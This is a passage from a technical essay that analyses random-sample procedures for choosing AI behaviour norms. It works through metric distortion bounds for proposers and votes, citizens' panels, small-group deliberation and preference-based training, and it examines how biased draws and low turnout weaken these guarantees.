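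The constant in the moment bound is then 5, and the tail is (2/(c − 3))^k for c above 5. Neither result is in the published papers, but both follow from the steps in those papers. The next table compares the number of proposers needed for a failure chance under 1%.

| c | Copeland rule | Any rule with distortion 3 | Plurality Veto, direct proof | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no bound | no bound | 12 | 3 |
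| 10 | no bound | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 22 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The main gain is at the low end. With twelve proposers and Plurality Veto, a company could say with 99% confidence that the norm's cost is at most 6 times that of the best available norm. That guarantee is still weak, but it's much closer to something people might care about than a factor of 12 or 22.

The numbers improve again if proposers can write exactly the norm they want. Gkatzelis and colleagues measure how strongly voters favour their first choice, and in the extreme case a voter is at distance zero from it. A proposer at distance zero from their own norm is exactly as far from the optimum as that norm is, so 2X becomes X and the tail with Plurality Veto is (1/(c − 3))^k for c above 4. This needs three proposers at c = 12 and two at c = 22, the fewest possible. Norms in free prose might come close to this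 case, since proposers aren't limited to a fixed list.

The star-shaped arrangement still rules out any guarantee for ratios below 3. For proposers in general, the inequalities above do not determine whether a guarantee holds for ratios between 3 and 5.

Plurality Veto can also reject a compromise that a majority prefers to each of its rivals, which the Copeland rule would elect. If hardly anyone ranks the compromise first, it starts with hardly any points, and a small group can remove them. The rule's distortion doesn't reflect this drawback. For a norm that millions of people have to live with, a company might reasonably prefer the Copeland rule despite its weaker bound. The order in which people subtract points could also cause disputes, though Kizilkaya and Kempe have a version in which everyone subtracts them at the same time.

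### Why a lottery in the final vote may not help

Randomised voting rules can have a distortion well below 3, and the best so far, by Cai, Frank and colleagues, achieves 2.1248. But these figures are averages, and a single run can be much worse.

For example, a coin toss between two evenly supported norms has a worst-case average ratio of 2, because one norm has a ratio of 1 and the other has a ratio of 3. In that case, a company that tosses the coin once has a 50% chance of getting the norm with the ratio of 3.

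More proposers can make the problem worse. Suppose one random voter picks the winner from the ballot, a method whose expected cost is at most three times that of the best norm on the ballot. In the two-camp case with a 1% minority, the minority's norm then wins with probability 0.03% if there are two proposers and 0.4% if there are 53. A larger group of proposers is more likely to put the minority's norm on the ballot, where it has a 1% chance of beating the majority's norm. Under a majority vote, the minority's norm loses if even one proposer comes from the majority.

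An average alone also limits the tail too weakly. Even if the optimum is on the ballot, an expected ratio of 2.1248 implies only that the ratio exceeds 22 with probability at most 9.7% (by Markov's inequality), and this bound doesn't fall as the number of proposers grows.

Some lotteries do have a limit on every possible result. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied maximal lotteries, which come from a game between two players. Each player names an option, and a random voter decides which of the two is better. The lottery is the mixture of options a player should use against an equally good opponent. Its expected distortion is 3, and they proved that every option it can elect has a cost ratio of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12. This is reassuring for a lottery, but Plurality Veto guarantees 3 on the same ballot. If the final vote used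 a maximal lottery, the same argument as before would give SC(W) ≤ 8.12μ + 16.25X, which gives no information about ratios below 24.

Cai, Gao and colleagues also note that voters can feel uneasy about lotteries that might elect a broadly unacceptable option. Under this procedure, the public already has to accept one lottery, in the choice of proposers. A second lottery in the final vote would be harder to defend and would weaken the protection against an unlucky first draw.

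### Where the guarantee is true but empty

These bounds are informative only when they are below the largest cost ratio that can occur. If anyone's cost from any norm is at most D, then every norm's social cost is also at most D, and the cost ratio is at most D/μ however the organisers choose. A bound that starts at 11 is therefore informative only if μ is below D/11, meaning the average person's complaint about the best norm is less than an eleventh of the worst possible complaint. The direct bound for Plurality Veto starts at 5, so it requires μ below D/5.

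In the two-camp case, D is 1 and μ is the minority's share s. If the minority wins, its own members are content, so the largest possible ratio is (1 − s)/s, slightly below D/μ. The table compares the actual chance of a minority victory with the published bound, for seven proposers and a vote by everyone.

| Minority share | Cost ratio if its norm wins | Actual chance | Published limit on the chance |
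|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1 in 610 | none |
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 78,125 | none |
| 10% | 9 | 1 in 10 million | none |
| 5% | 19 | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 46 |
| 1% | 99 | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 4.8 million |

The published limit matters only for minorities smaller than one twelfth, and the direct bound with Plurality Veto matters only for those smaller than one sixth. In a 60/40 split, no method of choosing can produce a cost ratio above 1.5. A low ratio in such a dispute is therefore no evidence that a company chose well, since it could toss a coin or pick the norm that suits its business and still truthfully announce a ratio of at most 1.5.

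This is awkward because deeply divided publics are a main reason to want a fair procedure. If 55% of people want a chatbot to stay neutral on abortion even when a user asks it to take a side, and 45% want it to comply, the cost ratio can't exceed 1.22 anyway, so the theorem adds nothing. The procedure still almost always gives the majority its way in a two-way dispute, but an ordinary referendum on the two norms would do the same.

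With more than two camps, the procedure can miss the best norm and still satisfy the guarantee. Suppose ten equally large groups each want a chatbot to answer moral questions from their own tradition. Everyone has cost 0 for their own tradition's norm, cost 1 for each of the others, and cost 0.5 for a neutral summary of all ten. The summary is the optimum, with a social cost of 0.5, but it is nobody's first choice, so nobody proposes it. However many proposers the organisers draw, one of the ten traditions wins, although 90% of people would have preferred the summary. The winner's social cost is 0.9, which gives a ratio of 1.8, well within a bound that starts at 5 or 11.

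The guarantee is most useful when almost everyone is close to some norm and the main danger is that the organisers happen to draw a few people with very unusual views. Even then, the organisers can't tell from the ballots whether μ is small enough for the bound to be informative, because the ballots record rankings but not costs.

The ballots show how clearly the winner beat each rival. Cai, Gao and colleagues use an inequality from earlier work to turn that margin into a limit on social cost. If a share θ of voters prefer one option to another, the first has at most 2/θ − 1 times the social cost of the second. A norm that beats a rival with 80% of the vote therefore has at most 1.5 times that rival's social cost, and one that wins with 51% could have up to 2.9 times. These limits hold in every run, regardless of luck in the draw, but they compare the winner only with norms that somebody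 proposed.

### The Cambridge simulation

The worst-case bounds don't show how well the procedure works in more ordinary conditions. Fain and colleagues ran a simulation on data from the 2015 participatory budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents decided how to spend $600,000. According to the City of Cambridge's *How Would You Spend $600,000 to Improve Cambridge?* (2015), residents submitted 540 ideas, which volunteers turned into 23 ballot projects from September to November. Unlike the procedure's proposers, these volunteers chose themselves.

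The data come from an experiment that followed the official vote. *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020) reports that the election had 3,273 voters, each with a 50% chance of seeing a "knapsack" ballot, on which a person picks any set of projects that fits within the total budget. The simulation uses the choices of 945 voters. These data suit the procedure well because each voter names one favourite out of a huge number of possible budgets.

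The ballots don't show how much a voter would dislike somebody else's budget, so Fain and colleagues imposed two measures of distance:

budget distance = 1 − (money spent on projects in both budgets) / $600,000

Jaccard distance = 1 − (number of projects in both budgets) / (number of projects in at least one)

Budget distance and Jaccard distance can differ considerably. The City of Cambridge (2015) announced seven winning projects, including $250,000 for a faster bus route and $40,000 for water bottle refill stations. If the bus project is removed from the winning budget, the budget distance from the original is 0.42 and the Jaccard distance is 0.14. If the refill stations are removed instead, the budget distance is only 0.07, but the Jaccard distance is still 0.14 because it gives every project equal weight.

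Fain and colleagues simulated each mechanism 1,000 times per measure, comparing random dictatorship with the full-participation procedure and with committees that both propose and vote. A few extra proposers made the results much less variable. Committees needed more members than the full vote needed proposers to do equally well. Both methods also did better on average than random dictatorship, even though random dictatorship has the better proven guarantee for the average. These results held under both measures.

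These results suggest that the procedure does better in ordinary cases than the worst-case constants indicate, but they can't confirm the theorem's numbers. Neither measure allows a distance above 1, so D is 1, and a ratio above 11 is possible only if the average voter is within 1/11 of the optimum. Under budget distance, voters would have to agree with the best budget on more than $545,000 of the $600,000 on average, which is hard to believe with 23 projects competing for the money. In all likelihood, we learn nothing about this election from the published guarantee, and the improvement in the simulation comes from the procedure's ordinary behaviour.

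The imposed distances limit the simulation in a more basic way. Fain and colleagues point out that they don't know how these voters would have compared two budgets. The simulation assumes that each voter prefers whichever budget is closer to their own, and then uses the same distances to score the result. A resident who cared only about the bus route would prefer any budget that includes it to one that doesn't, but under Jaccard distance the simulation might have them vote for a budget that leaves it out and shares more of their smaller projects. The simulated distances obey the triangle inequality because Fain and colleagues chose measures that do. The simulation therefore can't test whether residents' real dissatisfaction would obey it too.

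## How it differs from other ways of deciding by sample

Several other methods let a small sample of people decide for a large population or shape its decision. They differ in what participants must know about themselves and one another, and in whether their guarantees cover a single run or only the average over many runs.

### Two proposers and a referee

The most similar procedure is Random Referee, which Fain and colleagues published in 2018, two years before the theorem on k proposers. The organisers draw three people at random, and only those three take part. Two of them each name their favourite norm, and the third chooses between those norms.

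The average squared cost ratio of this method is at most 21, however many people and norms there are, so the average ratio is at most √21, or about 4.58.

The proof rests on the observation that the result is good whenever any two of the three people are close to the optimum O. If both proposers are close to it, so are both of their norms, and the referee can't do much harm. If the referee and one proposer are close, the referee has a good norm to choose and will reject it only for one they like at least as much, which can't be far from O either. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for the proposers' distances from O, and Z₃ for the referee's. By the triangle inequality,

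d(O, W) ≤ 2α, where α is the smaller of max(Z₁, Z₂) and Z₃ + min(Z₁, Z₂)

The social cost of the winner W is therefore at most μ + 2α, and its square is at most μ² + 4μα + 4α². Since α is at most Z₁ + Z₂, its average is at most 2μ, and the middle term adds at most 8μ². For the last term, the square of the smaller of two numbers is at most their product:

α² ≤ max(Z₁, Z₂) × (Z₃ + min(Z₁, Z₂)) ≤ Z₁Z₃ + Z₂Z₃ + Z₁Z₂

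Each product on the right involves two different people, whom the organisers drew independently, so its average is μ². The last term adds at most 12μ², so the total is at most (1 + 8 + 12)μ² = 21μ². As in the proof for k proposers, no one's distance is squared. Squaring a distance could make the average grow without limit.

A method that uses only people's top choices can't limit the average squared ratio. Suppose that no two people share any top choices. Whatever the method does with these lists, some person's choices win with probability at least 1/n. Everyone else might find this person's norms intolerable and be nearly content with any of the others, and the lists wouldn't show it. In that case the average squared ratio is at least (n − 1)²/(4n), or about 250,000 for a million people. Norms written in free prose come close to this situation, because two people rarely write the same text.

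Random Oligarchy, from the same paper, shows how much the referee's comparison matters. It asks three random people for their favourites, adopts any norm that at least two of them name, and otherwise picks one of the three favourites at random. If everyone words their norm differently, this is the same as random dictatorship. Its average ratio is at most 3, which is better than the bound of 4.58 proven for Random Referee, but its average squared ratio has no limit.

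By Markov's inequality, the chance that Random Referee gives a ratio above c is at most 21/c², or 4.3% at c = 22. The proof also gives a tighter limit that the paper doesn't state. The average of α² is at most 3μ², so the chance is at most 12/(c − 1)², or 2.7% at c = 22. Two proposers and a vote by everyone do somewhat better. With only two norms on the ballot, a single contest separates the winner from the closest proposer's norm, so the limit on the social cost falls from 9μ + 2X to 5μ + 2X. The chance is then at most (2/(c − 5))², or 1.4% at c = 22.

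A more important difference is that extra proposers don't make Random Referee safer. Fain and colleagues point out that with very many proposers, it turns into random dictatorship. The tail guarantee can improve with k only if more people also take part in the final choice.

### Panels that decide for everyone

In a citizens' assembly, a random panel discusses an issue and reaches a decision itself, without a final vote by everyone. Ireland's assembly of 2016–2018 had 100 randomly selected members and led to a national referendum on abortion. Most theoretical work on such panels assumes that the members find the option with the lowest total cost to themselves. It also assumes that everyone drawn takes part, which doesn't happen in real panels.

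Under these assumptions, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, asked how large a panel must be for its choice to have an expected social cost of at most (1 + ε)μ. With m options, a panel of size proportional to ln(m/ε)/ε² is enough, whatever the size of the population, and no selection method works with a substantially smaller one. The required size grows slowly with the number of options. For ε = 0.1, going from 23 options to the eight million possible budgets in Cambridge multiplies it by only about 3.3.

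But a panel writing in free prose has no limit on the number of norms it could write, so the result gives no finite panel size. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, every possible panel has a norm tailored to its members, with cost 3 for each of them and 9 for everyone else, while a general norm has a cost slightly above 3 for everybody. Every panel chooses its own norm, and if the panel is a small part of the population, the cost ratio is close to 3. If everyone has the same chance of a seat, the expected ratio can't exceed 3, but random dictatorship already guarantees that with one person, so in this worst case a panel of a hundred writing freely does no better.

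The case requires a separate norm for every possible panel, which may be far-fetched. Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* that a finite panel is enough even with infinitely many options, if the options vary along a limited number of dimensions. Options on the line from refusal to a full answer, for example, vary along only one. The required panel size is proportional to the number of dimensions.

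All these results concern the average. A uniformly random panel could consist entirely of people with extreme views, and the cost ratio of its choice could then grow in proportion to the population. Caragiannis and colleagues show that another selection method, Fair Greedy Capture, keeps the ratio below a constant in every possible draw. Everyone still has the same chance of a seat, but the method uses people's positions to spread the seats across the range of views. The organisers therefore have to know how far apart people's views are, or infer it from observable characteristics. For a norm about political neutrality, they would need to know in advance who thinks alike about it. The procedure with proposers and a vote needs no such information.

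### Why a panel can have a better constant

Brustle and colleagues also proved a tail guarantee for uniformly random panels, and it holds for any number of options. For any T above 2, the panel's choice is within distance Tμ of the optimum, except with probability δ, if the number of members is at least

2 ln(1/δ) / ln(T² / (4(T − 1)))

By the triangle inequality, a norm within Tμ of the optimum has a cost ratio of at most T + 1. A jury of 12 could therefore be 99% sure of a ratio below about 8.5, and an assembly of 100 of a ratio below about 3.9. The next table uses the sharper bounds to compare the number of people drawn for a 1% chance of failure with the numbers for the procedure.

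| Limit on the cost ratio, c | Panel that finds its own least-cost norm | Proposers, then a Copeland vote by everyone | Proposers, then Plurality Veto by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79 | no bound | no bound |
| 6 | 21 | no bound | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| 22 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

At c = 22, the panel needs more people because nobody outside it corrects an unlucky draw. It still needs only 6, compared with 11 for a committee that proposes and votes under the Copeland rule. Its main advantage is that it has a guarantee for every ratio above 3, whereas the bounds for voting start at 5 or 11.

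The advantage comes from assuming that the panel finds the norm with the smallest average distance from its own members. Let A be the members' average distance from O. Their average distance from the panel's choice, q, is then at most A, so q is within 2A of O. If the panel resembles the population, A is about μ and q is within about 2μ of O.

This doesn't yet give a tail guarantee, because a single member with extreme views could make A enormous. But that member's influence has a limit. Nobody can be better off under q than under O by more than the distance between the two norms, so a very remote member counts no more than one at distance d(O, q). If q is at least Tμ from O, then the members' distances from O, with any distance above Tμ counted as Tμ, must average at least Tμ/2. The same average over the whole population is at most μ. For T above 2, the panel would have to be unrepresentative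 by a fixed margin, and the chance of this falls exponentially with its size. (This is a shortened version of the proof by Brustle and colleagues.)

Votes don't show how strongly people feel, which is why the proof for the Copeland rule loses up to 8μ in the head-to-head contests. A panel that minimises its total cost weighs strong complaints against mild ones. It can also choose O itself, even if nobody proposes it.

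However, this requires members to compare the strength of their complaints on a common scale, which a ranking does not require. Brustle and colleagues doubt that real panels always find their least-cost option, because time is limited and members may act strategically, but their tail guarantee still depends on panels finding it.

A panel could instead vote on a fixed list. Caragiannis and colleagues cite an earlier result that the Copeland rule has a cost ratio of at most 5 + ε with high probability in this case, if the panel's size is proportional to ln(m)/ε². This method needs only rankings, but somebody else has to supply the list.

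The guarantee for T above 2 can't extend to T = 2. For any panel size, Brustle and colleagues give a case in which the choice is at least 2μ from the optimum with probability at least 1/4. In the two-camp case, for example, if the camps are almost equal, μ is just below 1/2, the norms are at distance 1, and a small panel picks the wrong one almost half the time. That mistake does little harm because the two social costs are nearly equal, so a large distance from the optimum does not always mean a large loss.

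### Groups of two or three

Large panels may also be poor places to compare complaints. Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, cite psychological research finding that people start to conform in groups of about five, and organisational research finding that conversations become less candid in groups of more than eight. They therefore study a method in which many very small groups each discuss two options and report which one they prefer, and the Copeland rule combines the reports.

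In their simplest model, a group picks the option with the lower total cost to its members. On the line from refusal at 0 to a full answer at 1, suppose 60% of people are at 0.49 and slightly prefer refusal, while 40% are at 1 and want a full answer. Refusal wins an ordinary vote by 60 to 40, although its social cost is 0.694 and that of a full answer is 0.306. If people decide in random pairs instead, a mixed pair chooses the full answer, because refusal would cost the two people 1.49 in total and a full answer 0.51. Refusal wins only in pairs where both people are at 0.49, which make up 36% of all pairs, so the full answer wins by 64 to 36.

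A majority vote depends on the median person, while social cost depends on the average. When people decide in groups, each report reflects an average over several people, and the median of such averages moves closer to the overall average as the groups grow. Goel and colleagues worked out how quickly this reduces the distortion:

| Method | Distortion is at most |
|---|---|
| Copeland rule, no groups | 5 |
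| Groups of two | 4.41 |
| Groups of three | 2.78 |
| Large groups of size g | 1 plus a term proportional to 1/g |

With groups of three, the distortion is already below 3, the lower limit for any deterministic rule that uses only individual rankings. In a second model, a group chooses at random but is more likely to choose an option the more strongly its supporters prefer it. The distortion is at most 3.35 for pairs, 2.31 for groups of three and 1.91 for groups of four.

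Pairs of people can do better if the two disagree. *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that takes each pair of options, matches as many people as possible with someone who prefers the other option, and combines the matched pairs' decisions with the individual votes. This method has a distortion of exactly 3, whereas rules that use only pairwise votes can't get below 3.11 without deliberation. With only two options, the distortion is 2 instead of 3. The organisers can estimate the outcomes from a sample with high probability, and in a large population hardly anyone would need to join more than one conversation.

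Comparing options two at a time is essential. If each group instead names its favourite among all options, the tailored norms from the previous example keep the distortion at 3 for groups of any fixed size.

Small groups would therefore fit the final vote of the procedure better than the proposal step. If the final vote has distortion D, the winner's social cost is at most D(μ + 2X), and the resulting tail guarantee starts at a ratio of 3D. For groups of three that is about 8.3, compared with 11 for an ordinary Copeland vote. As the groups grow, it falls towards 3, the limit that the star-shaped arrangement imposes on any ballot of people's favourites. (Neither paper considers this combination, but it follows from their bounds.)

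Both papers derive these gains from a model of conversation rather than from observed conversations, and both assume that the outcome depends on how strongly people feel. If it depends on who is more eloquent or stubborn, there is no reason to expect the same improvement. Goel and colleagues also analysed groups in which the strength of preferences matters less, and found that the bounds get worse, approaching that of random dictatorship.

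### Learning from comparisons of model outputs

AI companies already use a sample of people to shape model behaviour without asking anyone to write a norm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company fits a reward model that predicts these choices by scoring each response, then trains the AI model to produce responses with high scores.

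If people disagree, this amounts to an election. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the reward model ranks responses by the Borda rule:

Borda score of response y = chance that a random person prefers y to a random other response

Fitting adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

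The Borda rule tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, but near-duplicates can change its result. Suppose 60% of people prefer a refusal to a full answer. With only these two responses, refusal wins. If there is also a second full answer that everybody finds slightly worse than the first, refusal gets 60% against each full answer, so its score is 0.6. The first full answer wins because it gets 40% against refusal and 100% against its near-copy, which averages 0.7. A language model can easily produce many versions of the same answer, so the result may depend on how often it does. The Copeland rule, which applies if the company first reduces the judgments to majority verdicts, would still choose refusal.

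Real reward models can't score each response separately, because they have to generalise to new responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under this constraint, a reward model can give the lower score to a response that everyone prefers to the alternative. A majority vote between the two would always choose the response everyone prefers.

To measure how much people lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapted the idea of distortion. They don't assume that costs are distances. Instead, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and makes noisy choices:

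chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. Distortion is now the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the trained model provides, so a distortion of 2.5 means people get at least 40% of what they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes one comparison, no method can have a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards a maximal lottery over responses, achieves this limit exactly. They also showed that the Borda rule's distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². Alipour and Goyal (2026) closed most of this gap in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* by proving that the Borda and Copeland rules both have at most twice the lowest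 possible distortion.

| β | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion, achieved by Nash learning | Upper limit for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable. How often people make mistakes indicates how strongly they feel, since someone who is almost indifferent chooses nearly at random, while someone with a strong preference rarely errs. If people never made mistakes, their answers would show only the order in which they rank the options.

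The limit for the Borda rule applies only if training can move the model any distance from the original. In practice, companies keep the trained model close to the original. Gölz and colleagues proved that under this constraint, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, or have no limit if the pairs of responses come from an unfavourable distribution. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best model that stays equally close to the original.

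Alipour and Goyal's results are also relevant to the choice of rule for the final vote. Plurality Veto has the better bound when costs are distances, but in their model its distortion is at least β ln(m)/6, which grows with the number of options, m. But this exceeds the unavoidable β/2 only when there are more than 20 options, so it probably matters little for a ballot of a dozen proposals. Random dictatorship does far worse, with a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of options.

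All these guarantees concern average utility. An average is easier to accept for a chatbot's responses than for the choice of a norm, because a chatbot draws a new response in every conversation, so good and bad luck even out over millions of conversations. But the average over all users can be good even when one group is always badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this by letting the model respond differently to different users. With one comparison per user, their method achieves the optimal distortion bound for every group on a list at the same time, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Varying responses by user works for matters of taste, but some norms, such as what a model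 should refuse to explain to anybody, have to be the same for everyone.

Training on comparisons requires the least from participants, who only have to recognise the better of two responses. But the model generates those responses, so participants have no say in which options they compare. Training also produces a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than a written norm that people could read and dispute.

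| Method | What participants or organisers must know | Guarantee | Average or tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| k proposers, then a Copeland vote by everyone | Proposers know their favourite norm; voters can compare k norms | Ratio above c with probability at most (11/c)^k | Tail |
| Random Referee | Two people know their favourite; a third can compare two norms | Average squared ratio at most 21 | Average of the square, which limits the tail to 21/c² |
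| Uniformly random panel | Members can find the norm with the lowest total cost to themselves | Expected ratio near 1 with few enough options; ratio above T + 1 with probability at most δ, for T above 2 | Both |
| Fair Greedy Capture | The same, and organisers know how far apart people are | Ratio below a constant | Every draw |
| Groups of three, then the Copeland rule | Groups can tell which of two norms has the lower total cost to their members | Ratio at most 2.78 relative to the best norm on the list | Every run, apart from sampling error |
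| Standard training on comparisons | People can choose the better of two responses | Utility loss up to about a factor of β, or far more if the model must stay close to the original | Average |
| Nash learning | The same | Utility loss up to about a factor of β/2 | Average |

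## First premise: proposers and voters are fair samples

In Fain and colleagues' theorem, the proposers and voters come from the same list of people, and the social cost is an average over that list. Applying the theorem to a norm of AI behaviour therefore assumes that the list contains everyone whose cost counts, that each person is equally likely to be drawn, that the draws are independent, and that turnout is 100%.

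No real consultation is likely to achieve all of this. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on whether the draw or the vote falls short.

### Whose costs count

A norm for a chatbot also affects people who never use one. If the model describes shoplifting methods in detail, a shopkeeper without a computer may lose stock. Drawing proposers from a company's user accounts would be convenient for the company, but it would leave the shopkeeper out.

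People who don't use AI also hold different views about it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans from YouGov's online polling panel. Of those who don't use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it every day at work. The 6% or so who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the survey's list, and much less likely to want AI development slowed. But their answers about what the government should regulate were almost the same as everyone else's. So sampling only heavy users might matter little for one norm and a lot for another, and the organisers couldn't tell which without asking the people they had left out.

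Geography raises the same problem on a larger scale. The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. No register of the world's population exists, but a lottery can work without one. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the organisers of a worldwide assembly on food systems used an algorithm in September 2025 to pick random points on a map, drawing on a NASA database to give everyone a nearly equal chance. They then deliberately adjusted these chances, with caps for countries and a slightly higher allowance for places vulnerable to climate change. Democracy Without Borders reports that community partners help find potential members from these points, and that a second lottery fills the 105 seats.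 Although the points are random, the partners may not approach people at random.

The theorem works for any list of affected people, so it can't determine who belongs on the list. If a company draws proposers from among Americans and lets all Americans vote, the guarantee holds for the average cost to Americans and doesn't cover anybody else. A company could therefore satisfy the premise by defining the affected people narrowly. If everyone in the world counts, drawing only from Americans leaves out about 96% of them.

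### A biased draw

The over-representation factor, ρ, measures how unequal a draw is. It is the highest chance of selection that any person has, divided by the chance each person would have if everyone were equally likely to be selected. If the organisers leave out half the population and draw evenly from the rest, each remaining person's chance doubles, so ρ = 2.

With equal chances, a proposer's distance from the optimum O averages μ. With unequal chances, nobody's distance counts more than ρ times as heavily in that average, so it is at most ρμ. In the argument for the sharper bound, the limit on each proposer's chance of being too far from O therefore rises from 2/(c − 9) to 2ρ/(c − 9), which gives

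P(cost ratio > c) ≤ (2ρ/(c − 9))^k, for c above 9 + 2ρ

Fain and colleagues don't consider unequal chances, but the bound follows from their inequality. The table shows how many proposers are needed to keep the chance of exceeding c under 1%.

| Who has a chance of selection | ρ | Proposers for c = 22 | Proposers for c = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Half the population | 2 | 4 | 2 |
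| A quarter | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| A fifth | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| A tenth | 10 | no bound | 7 |

Leaving half the population out of the draw requires only one extra proposer at c = 22, because the people left out still vote and can reject a bad norm as long as one tolerable alternative is on the ballot. But if a company drew proposers only from its 5,000 employees on behalf of a billion people, ρ would be 200,000 and the bound would be worthless.

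The factor ρ is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the over-represented people are those farthest from the optimum. The proof needs only a limit on the proposers' average distance from O. If the draw over-represented people close to O instead, the guarantee would be stronger, though nobody could confirm this from the ballots.

The theorem assumes that proposers are drawn with replacement, but the common practice of drawing without replacement, so that nobody proposes twice, does no harm. Once the organisers have drawn someone who is far from O, a slightly smaller share of the remaining people are far from O, so the chance that all k proposers are far away is no higher than it would be with replacement.

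The other is to divide the population into equal groups, such as regions, and draw one proposer from each. Suppose there are two regions, and 10% of people in one and 30% in the other are too far from O, which is 20% of the whole population. Two proposers drawn from the whole population are both too far from O with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Drawing one from each region lowers that probability to 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Numbers with a fixed average have the largest product when they are all equal, so dividing the population this way never weakens the guarantee. Everyone within a group must still have the same chance of being drawn.

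### A biased vote

No later step corrects an unrepresentative final vote. Suppose only a share t of the population votes, and the voters are the people farthest from the optimum, O. The distances of all n people from O add up to nμ. In the worst case, the voters account for that whole sum, so their average distance is μ/t instead of μ.

The central group in the proof, which has to contain more than half of the voters, then reaches as far as 2μ/t from O instead of 2μ. Each of the two head-to-head contests in the chain adds up to 4μ/t instead of 4μ, so

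SC(W) ≤ μ + 8μ/t + 2X

The bound is 9μ + 2X at full turnout, 17μ + 2X at 50% turnout, and 161μ + 2X at 5%. Sampling more proposers can't offset low turnout, because it shrinks only X, and the μ term doesn't depend on which proposers are drawn.

Adding proposers can even make a bad outcome more likely. Suppose 2.6% of people want the chatbot to refuse all questions about shoplifting and everyone else wants it to answer. If 5% of the population votes, including all the refusers, the refusers cast 52% of the votes and win whenever refusal is on the ballot. The cost ratio is then 0.974/0.026, or about 37. Refusal gets onto the ballot 7.6% of the time with three fairly drawn proposers and 41% of the time with twenty. If everyone voted, refusal would win only if all three proposers came from the minority, which happens about once in 57,000 draws. Doubling the minority's chance of selection raises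 this to about one in 7,100, still far below 7.6%. An organiser with limited money should therefore spend it on getting a fair vote before correcting small biases in the draw.

Low turnout does not invalidate the original bound if the people who stay at home are like the people who vote, because the voters' average distance from O is then still μ. The bound can fail when voting is correlated with opinion, and an open invitation makes such a correlation likely. For example, Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) describes a state programme that let every resident of California comment on AI policy. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Most Californians may well agree, but residents who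 don't care about AI had little reason to take part.

### A thousand random voters in place of everyone

If the organisers draw a small random sample of voters, say 1,000 people, and all of them vote, this avoids the problem much more cheaply than a campaign for higher turnout.

By Markov's inequality, at most 40% of the population is more than 2.5μ from O. In a sample of 1,000, one would therefore expect at most about 400 such people. The proof needs more than half of the voters to be within the chosen radius, so it fails only if the sample contains 500 or more of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population, puts the chance of this at no more than

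e^(−2 × 1,000 × 0.1²) = e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion

Otherwise, the proof works as before with a radius of 2.5μ, and each of the two contests adds at most twice that:

SC(W) ≤ μ + 10μ + 2X = 11μ + 2X

This derivation is not in the paper either. The bound rises only from 9μ + 2X when everyone votes to 11μ + 2X, and with three proposers the chance of a ratio above 22 is still less than 1%. Even with just 100 random voters, a radius of 4μ gives a bound of 17μ + 2X, except with a probability of about 4 in a million.

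In a country of 100 million people, 5% turnout means five million voters, yet the worst-case guarantee is 161μ + 2X. A thousand randomly chosen voters give a much better guarantee because people's opinions don't affect whether they take part.

The sample size does not depend on the number of norms on the ballot, since the same central voters cover every contest. Sampling results for other rules are often less convenient. *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) studies a rule in which people approve several options instead of ranking them all. A random sample is enough for that rule too, but its size has to grow with the logarithm of the number of voters and options.

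All of this assumes that the 1,000 people all vote. If the organisers invite a random sample and only 15% respond, the worst case is the same as with 15% turnout, and the bound is about 54μ + 2X. Inviting more people until 1,000 have answered doesn't fix this, because the extra people also choose whether to respond.

### How public-input projects recruited and decided

The closest precedent is a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because the company's tools didn't track it. They also excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after running into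 data problems in a pilot without this filter.

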